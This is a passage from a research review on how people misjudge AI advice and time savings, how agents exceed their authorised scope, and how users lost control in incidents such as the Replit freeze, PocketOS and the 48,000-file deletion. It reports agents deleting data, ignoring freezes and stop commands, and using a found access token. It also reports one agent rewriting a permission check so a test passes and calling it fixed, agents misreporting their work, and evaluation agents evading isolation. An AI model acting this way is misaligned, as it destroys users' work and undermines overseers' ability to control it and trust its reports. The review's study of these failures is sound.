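People can also rely on advice too little. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes two experiments in which 89 people received suggestions from seven artificial advisers that differed in ability and in how well their stated confidence matched their accuracy. Participants gave too much weight to their own judgement, even when told how good they and the adviser were, and they lost the most by doing so with the best advisers.

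The results may differ because most people had no firm opinion on the film questions. People may be much less willing to accept advice that contradicts their considered judgement than a chatbot's answer when they have no opinion.

### Judging one's own score

Users can also misjudge how well they have done with a tool's help. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study by Daniela Fernandes and colleagues in which 246 people answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), using ChatGPT at least once on each, as required. On average, they thought they had got about 17 right, but the actual score was about 13. That was still around three more than an earlier group had scored without AI.

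In a second experiment with 452 people, the researchers offered a bonus to anyone whose estimate matched their score, but the group with ChatGPT still overestimated. Among people working alone, the weakest performers overestimated the most, a familiar pattern. With ChatGPT, strong and weak performers overestimated by similar amounts. ChatGPT users' confidence in individual answers was also a poor guide to whether those answers were correct, much like the estimates in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

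ChatGPT scored higher by itself than these people did with its help, so they would probably have done better, on average, by accepting every answer. They overestimated how well they had done with the tool and also lost points by overruling it. A warning that made them more sceptical might have corrected their estimates but lowered their scores.

Participants who scored higher on a test of AI literacy were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) similarly found that, in a science task, students' ratings of their own AI skills did not predict how they regulated their use of a language model or how well they did. A user's belief that they know when to trust a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that they do.

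### Expected and actual time savings

People may also turn to AI because they expect it to save time. Two papers from May 2026 tested this on small tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling error or summarising an article. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and another group did them.

*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the smaller of the two, found that people accurately predicted their times without AI but underestimated their times with AI by almost a minute. AI sped up the harder tasks by 26 seconds on average, but it added nearly two minutes to one logic problem, largely because people had to read and understand GPT-4o's long answers.

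The larger paper, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, covers three studies with 2,691 people. The predicted and actual averages were:

| | Without AI | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

On the easier half of the tasks, AI made people 10 seconds slower. They spent more time writing prompts than reading and using the replies, even though they copied 41 per cent of the prompts from the instructions.

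People who could choose as they worked also used AI on 47 per cent of the tasks, while a separate group said they would prefer to use it on 33 per cent. Having the chatbot right below the answer box may explain some of that difference. Using AI also made people more likely to choose it again, at least for a few minutes. Those who had to do two tasks with AI then chose it for 44.5 per cent of the next ones, compared with 27.7 per cent for people who had done the first two alone. They were also less inclined to agree that the tasks were faster without AI, so a little experience made their beliefs less accurate.

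These people misjudged how much time the tool saved them, a mistake they could make without accepting any wrong answers. They could have discovered this by timing their work. Using AI could still have been a sensible choice, because those assigned to use it found the work less tiring than those who did it alone, even though it took just as long.

### Experienced developers

Experienced professionals can misjudge how AI affects their speed, even on their own projects. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had experienced open-source developers list the tasks they planned to do, then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Yu and colleagues note that the developers had expected AI to make them faster.

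The result is now a poor guide to the effect of AI on programming. In a February update, METR (2026) described a second experiment, begun in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers finished tasks in an estimated 18 per cent less time, and the new ones in an estimated 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals included a slowdown of up to 9 per cent.

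METR considers even these estimates unreliable, and probably too low, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also put people off. Between 30 and 50 per cent of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, and one said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Based on its conversations with developers, METR thinks that by early 2026 AI was probably speeding them up more than its 2025 estimate suggested.

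A developer who believed throughout this period that AI saved time would have been wrong at first and probably right a year later, without having learned anything in between. METR warns that developers' own reports of large speedups can still be quite unreliable. Its first trial is good evidence that skilled people can misjudge how a tool affects their work, but it doesn't show how many misjudge it now.

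### Deferring to a chatbot in private life

Experiments use questions with known answers, but people also ask chatbots what to say to a partner or whether a friend is treating them badly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, using software that protects users' privacy. They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe false things, adopt value judgements that aren't their own, or act against their values. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic.

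A severe risk of distorted beliefs, the most common kind of severe case, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked Claude for romantic messages, sometimes over more than 100 exchanges, and seemed to send what it wrote with few or no changes. Claude also told them how many hours to wait before replying.

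These figures measure the potential for harm rather than overtrust. Deferring to someone else's wording can be a good choice, and Sharma and colleagues don't count deference as harmful in itself. A single transcript rarely shows whether the advice was bad or what the user did with it. The figures also don't measure how often people accept ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong date or a faulty formula.

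A few conversations continued long enough to show regret. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". If the second remark is accurate, that user accepted advice despite having a reason to doubt it, as overtrust requires. But hindsight may have made the intuition seem clearer than it was.

This kind of regret comes too late to affect a rating given during the chat. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more approval than average. Ratings also help train chatbots. Sharma and colleagues tested a model trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and found that it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential for harm.

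## Authorised scope: how often agents do more than they were asked

An agent with access to a user's email can send a message without the user deciding to send it, whereas a chatbot's draft goes out only if the user sends it. Users of agents therefore have to think about which actions their request permits, as well as whether the work is good.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, imagine a user called Emily who asks an agent to look through her inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. Emily finds that the deleted emails were only promotions, so she has lost nothing she wanted, but she had meant to decide for herself.

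### What a request permits

Authorised scope is the set of actions a user's request permits, whether stated or reasonably implied. Overreach is any action an agent takes outside that set. Zhang and colleagues take the idea from the law of agency, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf, under that person's control. The most basic duty in such a relationship is to stay within the assigned authority, and Zhang and colleagues consider exceeding it a failure even when no harm follows.

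For coding agents, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, turn the definition into a formula. If A is the set of actions that the prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly, then

overreach = (action not in A) and (it changes something, or reads something sensitive)

The list of sensitive places includes the history of typed commands and the folder that holds login keys. Reading an unrelated README file does not count as overreach under this definition, and neither does announcing a plan to delete something without deleting it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) similarly separates action overreach, such as phoning an airport when the task didn't include a call, from data overreach, such as reading someone's bank activity to help with a trip budget.

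The difficulty in applying the formula is determining A. Conventional software has a list of who may do what, but an agent is given an instruction such as "tidy this folder", and someone has to decide what that covers.

### Mistakes, attacks and wrong guesses

Some unwanted actions come from doing an authorised task incompetently. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, a benchmark of boundary violations by coding agents, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put a file from one project into another and asked agents to remove the file that didn't belong. Some agents skipped the necessary checks and deleted the wrong file.

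Qu and colleagues describe a different kind of failure, in which a user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to make a failing test pass. The test failed because a permission check refused everyone, so the agent rewrote the check to let everyone in and reported the problem as fixed.

One way to tell a mistake from overreach is to ask whether the user would have accepted the action if the agent's beliefs had been correct. If the deleted file really had been the stray one, the user would have been satisfied. The rewritten permission check was overreach by this test, because the agent had read the code correctly and still opened an admin panel to everybody. According to the account Davidov received, his agent mistook a folder of photographs for an empty one, so that loss looks more like a mistake.

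A third party can also push an agent out of scope by planting instructions in something it reads. The damage may look the same, but the defence is different. Agents also overreach without an attacker. In matched tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that agents overreached in 23.5 per cent of runs under ordinary pressures, from sources such as work files and other people's messages, and in 17.6 per cent of runs with malicious instructions.

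Finally, an agent can interpret a vague request reasonably and still guess wrong. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who asked "could we paginate?" The agent added infinite scrolling, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page. Infinite scrolling is a fair reading of the request, so the agent stayed within its scope, although it misread what the developer wanted.

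### Hard cases

Qu and colleagues illustrate overreach with a request to clean up a folder. The folder contains a README, some notes, a temporary file, a leftover system file and .env.old, which looks like rubbish but holds the only copy of the passwords for a live database. In their illustration, three of four coding agents deleted .env.old.

The agents' behaviour is partly understandable, since most people who ask for a cleanup want old files gone. An agent also can't easily check what .env.old contains, because the list of sensitive places covers files of this kind, and opening one without permission might itself count as overreach. The safe course is to delete the two obvious pieces of rubbish and ask about the rest.

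How the agent deletes the file also matters. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clear generated files out of a downloads folder. Putting a thumbnail in the Trash is reasonable because the user has 30 days to restore it, but deleting it permanently is much harder to justify. On this view, deleting .env.old would be a forgivable guess only if the agent put it in the Trash.

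It can also be hard to tell whether a question is a request for a change. One developer in the study by Tang and colleagues asked "why is slide 2 showing landscape". The agent took this as a complaint and changed the document's shape to 4:3, although the developer wanted the whole presentation in 16:9 landscape. A rule against editing anything after a question would have prevented this, but it would also have stopped the agent from adding pagination for the developer who asked "could we paginate?" and did want the work done. If an agent answers the question and offers to make the change, the user has to send one more message.

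People disagree about where scope ends. Pochampally wrote 12 pairs of scenarios in which an agent takes the same action after the user asks for either that action or something narrower. In one pair, the user asks the agent either to move a meeting or only to check the next day's calendar for clashes and report back, and the agent moves the meeting in both cases. Three computer science students judged whether the agent should go ahead. They voted in favour 80.6 per cent of the time when the user had asked for the action and 52.8 per cent of the time when the user hadn't. A majority still favoured acting in 8 of those 12 unrequested cases. Ten AI models judged the same pairs far more strictly. Their rates of choosing to act fell by 78 to 100 percentage points when the user hadn't asked for the action.

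Only three students voted, but their votes suggest that a strict definition of overreach includes some actions that users would accept. The models may also be less strict in real work. Every model asked the user less often when carrying out a task with tools than when judging a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent.

Users' regrets don't reliably show how often agents do more than they were asked. In *Assistant or Actor?*, by Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. They often wished it hadn't acted without showing them first, even when they rated the result a success, which the paper calls "delegation regret". Their wish for the agent to ask first was strongest when it emailed a professor, at 4.65 out of 5. But the task was to draft and send that email, so some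 of them may have regretted an action they had authorised.

### When nobody writes down the limits

Qu and colleagues first tested 76 scenarios, each with two versions of the prompt. The versions were identical except that one had a block headed "Scope of consent" stating what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code, running a model called GLM-4.6, overreached in none of the scenarios with the block and in 13 (17.1 per cent) without it. With Anthropic's own Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 3.9 per cent with the block and 15.8 per cent without it.

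A benchmark that spells out the limits in a consent block tests whether an agent can follow a list, and Claude Code with GLM-4.6 would have received a perfect score on such a test. Most users never write a consent block before asking for a cleanup, so the version without one is closer to what they experience.

The size of the effect is much less certain. The researchers chose the 76 scenarios by hand, and repeating one of the other tests with a different random seed gave 6.6 per cent instead of 21.1. They then built a larger set of 500 scenarios that also varied the style of the prompt, the layout of the files and the number of distractions. With GLM-4.6, Claude Code overreached in 14.4 per cent of scenarios where the prompt didn't mention limits and in 11.8 per cent of those where it declared things out of scope. The 2.6-point gap could easily be due to chance. Adding a sentence about scope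 may still be worthwhile, but it probably won't bring the rate to zero.

The choice of product made a bigger difference in the larger set. These are the shares of scenarios with overreach when four coding agents ran the same three models:

| Coding agent | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
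| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

OpenHands completed 74.8 per cent of the tasks, slightly more than the other agents, so its low rates didn't come from doing less work. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to its habit of asking before continuing. However, they had switched off the confirmation settings in OpenHands, Claude Code and Codex, so it isn't clear how much of the difference this habit explains. With those settings off, the table shows what agents do when nobody approves their actions.

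The true rates are probably a little lower. The tests used automatic rules to flag overreach, and when people reviewed 50 runs, they rejected 6 of the 25 flags. All six came from one type of scenario with a faulty rule. In a repeat of the Claude Code test with GLM-4.6, that type accounted for about 11 of the 62 flags.

Zhang and colleagues tested more recent models on 286 tasks built from 44 documented cases of overreach. They ran each task with 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and surrounding software, and the agents overreached in 19.2 per cent of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 per cent for the best combination, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6 per cent for the worst, which used GLM 5.3. Letting the models reason for longer made almost no difference.

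In every task, the agent could finish the work without overreaching, but nothing prevented it from overreaching. It could consult a simulated user, who refused anything out of scope. Agents overreached in 14.0 per cent of the runs in which they consulted this user before finishing, compared with 21.6 per cent of the other runs. Asking may have prevented some overreach, or agents may have asked more often in tasks where they were less likely to overreach.

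Each benchmark puts agents through the same set of difficult situations, so it can show which ones cope better. A 19 per cent failure rate in these tests doesn't mean that an ordinary request has a 19 per cent chance of going wrong. The two sets of results also don't show whether newer models have improved, because the benchmarks use different tasks.

### Complaints from real use

Tang and colleagues analysed 20,574 sessions of ordinary work in which developers used coding agents between September 2024 and April 2026. They used GPT-5.4 to search the logs for episodes where a developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done. It found 16,118 such episodes, of which 10.2 per cent involved "self-initiated overreach", meaning that the agent went beyond the stated scope.

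That is a share of complaints, not of sessions. It comes to about 1,640 episodes, which would affect at most 8 per cent of sessions if each occurred in a different one.

The study can't count overreach that nobody objected to. A second pass by the model discarded nearly 13,800 of the episodes it had first extracted, and 15 per cent of those, or roughly 2,060, were unrequested actions with no sign that the developer minded. That is more than the number of overreach complaints that remained. Some of these developers were probably glad of the extra work and others may not have noticed it, but the chat logs don't show which.

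The label is also narrower than overreach as defined here. In another 38.3 per cent of episodes, the agent broke an explicit constraint, and in some of these it went well outside its scope, as when a developer asked for a minimal database change and got a full migration. The labels are fairly reliable. Experts confirmed 93 per cent of a sample of episodes as real breakdowns, and they agreed with the model's label for the type of problem 84 per cent of the time. But the logs come from developers who chose to make them public, and most don't record which model was used.

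Over the last 15 months of the data, developers complained less often per message, and a shrinking share of their complaints was about overreach. This may be because agents improved or because developers watched them less closely.

Developers can also complain that an agent asks too many questions. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy of delegation failures and extracted 6,623 reported failures from 163,487 Reddit posts. The agent expanded the task without permission in 7.5 per cent of these failures, took a consequential action without asking in 4.2 per cent, and asked needlessly in 1.2 per cent.

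Reddit posts don't show that agents ask too little three or four times as often as they ask too much. People post about what upsets them, and 73 experienced users rated needless questions among the least serious failures, at 1.93 out of 5. How often these users had encountered each kind of failure was also almost unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit.

Pochampally's benchmark compares the two errors more directly, using 149 short scenarios, each decided by a majority of the three students. The ten models acted in 20 to 59 per cent of the cases where the students would have stopped, and held back in 19 to 29 per cent of the cases where the students would have acted. GPT-5.6 Sol's rates were 55 and 19 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 5's were 37 and 20. A single model can therefore make both errors, and making it more cautious in every case would reduce the first but increase the second.

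### What a finished task conceals

Users commonly judge an agent by whether the job is done. In one test, Qu and colleagues asked Claude Code, running GLM-4.6, to deploy a service to a staging server, where developers try things out before release. The agent searched the history of typed commands, found an old database password, saved it in a settings file and deployed the service. A user who opened the service would see that it worked and have no reason to look further.

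Benchmarks that check only the result also miss what an agent does beyond its task, so Zhang and colleagues score each run separately for completing the task and for staying within scope. Do and colleagues also score the two separately. When they asked Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 to run or test code, it failed the task in only 0.5 per cent of runs. But it left files nobody had requested in 79 per cent, and in 28 per cent it changed the computer's setup more than the task required, for example by installing software.

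The 79 per cent figure is less serious than it sounds, because many of these files were test scripts, which are a natural way to test code. The complaint is mostly about clutter. The same paper's most striking figure, 98.5 per cent, combines failing to read necessary files with reading unnecessary ones. Do and colleagues mainly describe the first, which is carelessness rather than overreach. The changes to the computer's setup are better evidence of overreach. A model graded them, but its grades matched those of human judges 92.5 per cent of the time. Its grades for whether the task was complete matched only 72 per cent of the time, so the 0.5 per cent figure is rough.

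The agent's closing message may not help users notice that it did more than they asked. Of the complaints that Tang and colleagues collected, 22.6 per cent involved agents reporting their own work inaccurately. One participant in the study by Mittal and colleagues had learned to review the list of changed files instead of trusting the agent's summary. That would reveal a deleted backup, but an agent that reads someone's bank activity may not change any files.

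The 73 users also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice, including cases where an agent takes a consequential step without asking. They mostly based these expectations on written scenarios, and people who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to spot. Still, a user who checks only results can have good reason to trust an agent's work while overestimating their control over how the agent does it.

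### Who should draw the line

One response is for users to state limits explicitly, since models can follow them when they are stated. Pochampally gave three models written policies on when to act and when to ask, and the models scored between 97.3 and 100 per cent. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which tests agents on office work, reports that naming the required checks largely fixed the agents' failures, although only one of the four improvements remained significant after statistical correction.

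The opposing view is that agents should infer ordinary limits, as people do. Someone who asks a colleague to clear a desk doesn't expect to have to say that a passport left on it should be kept. A user could rule out every unwanted action in advance only by predicting what the agent might do, and first-time users of agents were poor at predicting this.

Agents also break stated limits more often in real sessions than the near-perfect test scores suggest. Tang and colleagues attribute 36.5 per cent of complaints to agents not following a clear instruction and 15.4 per cent to vague or inconsistent instructions. The two findings are compatible because Pochampally's tests involved a single decision with the rule in plain view, whereas a real session may contain dozens of instructions, some given long before. Complaints also overstate disobedience, because developers have no reason to complain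 when an agent obeys. The model that assigned the causes agreed with experts only 72 per cent of the time, so the percentages are approximate.

In the comparison of coding agents, Sonnet 4.6 received the same requests in all four products, yet overreached in 1.1 per cent of scenarios in one and 27.7 per cent in another. Vague wording therefore can't explain the difference. Do and colleagues also found that the surrounding software affected how the same model misbehaved, and they trace some unwanted edits in OpenHands to a file tool that can write even when the task only requires reading. Users know best how they like their files arranged, but the companies that build these products decide which tools an agent has and when it stops to ask. Much of the overreach seems to depend on those decisions.

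## Instructions and enforced limits: cases in which users lost command

A user who wants an agent to leave something alone can instruct it to do so or block its access. In several well-publicised losses, users had only given instructions, and they seem to have expected more protection than those instructions provided.

### Telling and preventing

An instruction is part of the text that the model works from. "Don't delete anything" makes a delete command less likely, but the model can still produce one. It may misread the instruction or give more weight to another goal, or the software may have dropped the instruction when condensing the text of a long job. An enforced limit applies after the model produces a command, when the surrounding software or the computer's operating system blocks it. For example, an account can let the agent read a folder but not change it.

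The chance that an agent causes a loss at a given step is therefore a product:

P(loss) = P(agent issues a harmful command) × P(command takes effect | agent issues it)

Instructions make an AI tool less likely to issue a harmful command, while enforced limits make such a command less likely to take effect. If each command independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying something, and a job takes 300 commands, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 3 per cent. An instruction that made harmful commands ten times rarer would reduce that to 0.3 per cent, and a limit that blocked them all would reduce it to zero.

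Enforced limits often have gaps. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes how Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug in December 2025, inherited an engineer's elevated access. Changes to live systems normally needed two people's approval, but this access let the agent bypass that rule. It deleted and recreated an environment, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

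### A freeze that existed only in words

In July 2025, the venture capitalist Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a freeze, telling the agent "NO MORE CHANGES without permission". On 18 July he woke to find that the thousands of entries he had added to the app's database were gone, according to *I destroyed months of your work in seconds*. The agent acknowledged that it had deleted the database during the freeze.

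Software teams use "freeze" for a period when nobody may change a live system, and they often enforce it with software that blocks changes. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, and nothing else prevented the agent from changing the live data. Wang and colleagues point out that the freeze was in the same channel as his other instructions, and they call a prohibition of this kind "a request the agent weighs against others".

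Lemkin later reported that the agent had told him a rollback couldn't restore the database. He tried one anyway, and it worked.

### An inbox and a stop command

In 2026, a director of alignment at Meta, whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend, lost control of the agent OpenClaw. She had told it to "confirm before acting" on her email, but it began deleting messages in bulk. Wang and colleagues report that she repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, with no effect. By the time she got to her computer and ended the program, the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

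She said the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. She thought her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation and lost her instruction. If so, her tests were sound evidence of how the software handled short jobs, but not of what it would do once the instruction was gone.

A typed "stop" is also an instruction, so it works only if the software passes it to the model and the model follows it. Ending the program doesn't depend on the model.

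### A token with more power than its owners knew

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. In April 2026, its founder, Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. The agent was working on a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login details. It found an access token, a key that lets one program use another, and used it to send a delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the data.

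Several things could have led Crane to think the data was safe. According to Wang and colleagues, PocketOS had obtained the token for managing web domains. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reported that the token's owners hadn't realised it allowed this kind of access. PocketOS also had backups, but Railway stored them on the same volume (a virtual disk) as the database, so they were lost with it.

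Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but only if they had deleted it through the website. When a program sent the same command through Railway's API, its interface for other software, Railway deleted the volume immediately. A Railway employee explained this in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about another customer's deletion on 13 April. Railway's documentation also warned that deletion through the API was permanent, but someone who knew only about the 48-hour window could easily have missed the exception.

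Reports conflict on whether the agent broke a rule. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrote that it ignored a safeguard against destructive actions without permission. But the rule in the agent's confession, as quoted by eDiscovery Today (2026), covers "destructive/irreversible git commands". Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a database volume isn't a git command. The deletion clearly went against the spirit of the rule, but software that enforced the rule exactly as written would have allowed it.

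Accounts of the damage also changed. Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the newest recoverable backup was three months old, and Mallett quotes him as saying that three months of reservations were gone. Railway then recovered the database. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, said that PocketOS had all its data back, and Tom's Hardware described the recovery as "apparently in full". Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to API deletions (Railway, 2026).

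### A copy that led back to the original

In September 2026, a developer using Claude Code on Windows reported losing 48,218 files in 103 seconds. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, says he had asked the agent to refresh a "mirror", a copy of his project. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) adds he had told it to work on copies and leave the original alone. The details come from the developer's Reddit post, which has since been deleted (TechRadar, *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*), and nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

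The existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the original project and deleted files there. Of the 55,550 deleted files listed in its log, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer identified the rest as live files. The script deleted more than 500 files a second, so a user who stopped it after ten seconds would still have lost thousands.

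The deletion of the original files looks more like a mistake than overreach, because the agent set out to clear the copy but its script treated the originals as part of it. For the same reason, a more forceful instruction not to touch the original probably wouldn't have helped. If the agent's account had lacked permission to change the original folder, the deletion would have failed whether the agent misunderstood the instruction or disregarded it.

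Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts which files commands can reach. On Windows, it requires WSL2, an additional Linux system, according to Antipov. A developer who had read about the sandbox could therefore have assumed he had a protection that his setup didn't support.

The script also damaged the project's local Git history. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents, and the developer had no current copy elsewhere. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* described the history as unrecoverable.

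InternetUA reports that this was the last of 11 repair tasks, and that the first ten had gone well. Those successes were only limited evidence that the last task would go well too. Even if every task had a 26 per cent chance of going wrong, ten in a row would succeed about one time in 20. Rebuilding the mirror was also a different kind of job, so the earlier tasks may have been a poor guide to it.

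### Lecture notes and a lunch break

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes. While he was at lunch, it deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law, according to his post, which PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) reproduces. There is no report that he had told it not to delete anything, and few people would think to add such an instruction to a request about page numbers.

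Cross (2026) points out in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that the cause remains unclear because Baude hasn't disclosed which model and interface he used. The agent may have misread the request, its file tools may have had a bug, or it may have had wider access than Baude intended. Baude recovered everything from Dropbox's version history, which the agent couldn't reach.

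### When experts set the limits

Professionals who run agents can also misjudge the limits on them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but METR found that they had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. Unlike Lemkin, OpenAI had chosen a suitable kind of protection, an enforced limit, but it overestimated how well the isolation worked.

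### What an apology can show

Agents often write apologies after a loss, and some include an explanation. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that the message to Baude blamed "my own carelessness". Its *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* covers another case, in which the agent's explanation was "Sorry, typo". Crane called the PocketOS confession "the agent on the record, in writing".

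A model writes a confession as it writes any other text, by continuing what is already there. By that point, the text includes the commands, evidence that data is missing and usually angry messages from the user. An apology that admits fault is a likely continuation whatever caused the deletion. If someone gave the same log to a different model and asked why it had deleted the files, that model could well produce a similar confession even though it had deleted nothing.

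The log shows which commands the agent ran, but not the calculations that made one command more probable than another, so the agent's statement "I panicked" is very weak evidence of anything like panic. Reasoning the model wrote before the command would be better evidence because nobody had complained yet. Even that reasoning might leave out what influenced the choice. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* adds that agents run on the same obsequious models as consumer chatbots, which is a reason to expect them to accept blame readily.

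The statements in a confession that can be checked are more useful. The developer with the mirror came back to a message telling him to stop and read because something had broken, and the script's log supported it. But the message to Baude also said that his files couldn't be restored, and Lemkin's agent was wrong about the rollback. A user who believed either message might have given up on data that was still recoverable.

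A confession can also draw attention away from other causes. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had "decided to do it on my own". Even if that accurately described what happened inside the model, it wouldn't explain why a token for managing domains could delete a database, or why the backups were on the same volume. Railway's engineers could find both reasons without the agent's account.

### Which failures recur

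Wang and colleagues looked for patterns in two public databases of AI incidents, which held 3,754 records in June 2026. They kept 695 incidents in which a deployed system had failed someone who used or encountered it. They define "agent" broadly, including chatbots and voice assistants. In 453 incidents, a person was involved at each step, and in the other 242 the agent took the lead.

They identified 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could involve several. These five bear most directly on control:

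| Kind of failure | Incidents | Agent took the lead | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent goes beyond what the user delegated | 261 | 91 | Asked to find cheap eggs, OpenAI's Operator bought some |
| The user can't easily pause, redirect or constrain it | 81 | 36 | Replit's freeze |
| The problem is visible, but too late to prevent the effect | 60 | 54 | PocketOS |
| An attempt to stop it or hand over to a person fails | 42 | 17 | The OpenClaw inbox |
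| Nobody can properly undo or correct the result | 42 | 20 | Google's Antigravity deleted a whole drive partition |

Agents took the lead in 35 per cent of all incidents, but in 90 per cent of those where people noticed the problem too late. That fits the speed of the deletions at PocketOS and in the mirror project. However, Wang and colleagues warn that the counts describe what people reported, and they draw no conclusions from how much the counts differ.

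The counts also omit many relevant incidents. When the researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had not selected, they found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, they missed about 230 in total. All 23 fitted the 12 existing kinds of failure, so the list of kinds seems more complete than the counts.

The controls that worked were often outside the conversation. The OpenClaw user had to end the program on her computer. In a simpler case, a German man's Alexa began playing loud music at two in the morning while he was away, and he couldn't stop it from his phone. His neighbours called the police, who entered the flat and unplugged the device.

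Wang and colleagues argue that these failures often depend more on how a company or user sets up an agent than on the model's competence. This is hard to test from incident reports alone, because they rarely show what the same model would have done with a different setup, but Qu and colleagues' comparison of coding agents supports it.

### What anecdotes can and can't establish

Stories like these don't show how often agents destroy data. If people gave agents a million file-handling jobs a day and one in a million ended in a serious loss, there would still be 365 such losses a year. The press also favours ironic cases, such as an alignment researcher who can't stop her own agent. The benchmark rates of overreach don't show how often agents destroy data either.

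One case can disprove a claim that something is impossible. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway's chief executive told Crane that it "1000% shouldn't be possible", according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Anyone who believed that a deleted volume could always be recovered for 48 hours was wrong, even if the error rarely mattered. A user who thought such a loss was merely unlikely may have been right.

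Critics also blame the users. InternetUA cites a bot-written summary of the Reddit discussion of the 48,000 files, according to which the community thought the developer had neglected basic practices. Crane's company had left a powerful token where an agent could find it and relied on backups that Railway's documentation warned would be deleted with the volume. A faulty script could have done the same damage in both cases. Abdelwahab similarly notes that Railway's API treated the agent's command exactly as it would have treated one from a routine program.

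These criticisms are largely fair, but a careless user can also have a false belief about control. PocketOS could have checked the token's permissions, and it also misunderstood them. Giving the agent too much access meant there was no enforced limit, and PocketOS's owners apparently didn't know that.

It is hard to tell whether the developer with the mirror believed his instruction would work. Telling an agent not to touch the original takes a few seconds, so he might have done it without much faith in it. He may have lacked a current remote copy because he trusted the instruction, or because he had never got round to making one. The alignment director, by contrast, said that weeks of success on the test inbox had made her overconfident.

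Baude left the agent alone with his files during his lunch break, but this is weaker evidence of overtrust than it first appears. If he knew that Dropbox kept old versions, he was taking a fairly small risk. If he didn't, he had more control over the outcome than he realised.

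## Approval: whether confirming each action gives the user control

Many agents ask the user before taking a risky step. Unlike Lemkin's freeze, this permission prompt is an enforced limit, because a delete command can't run until someone clicks "allow". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent asks by default before every file write and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer).

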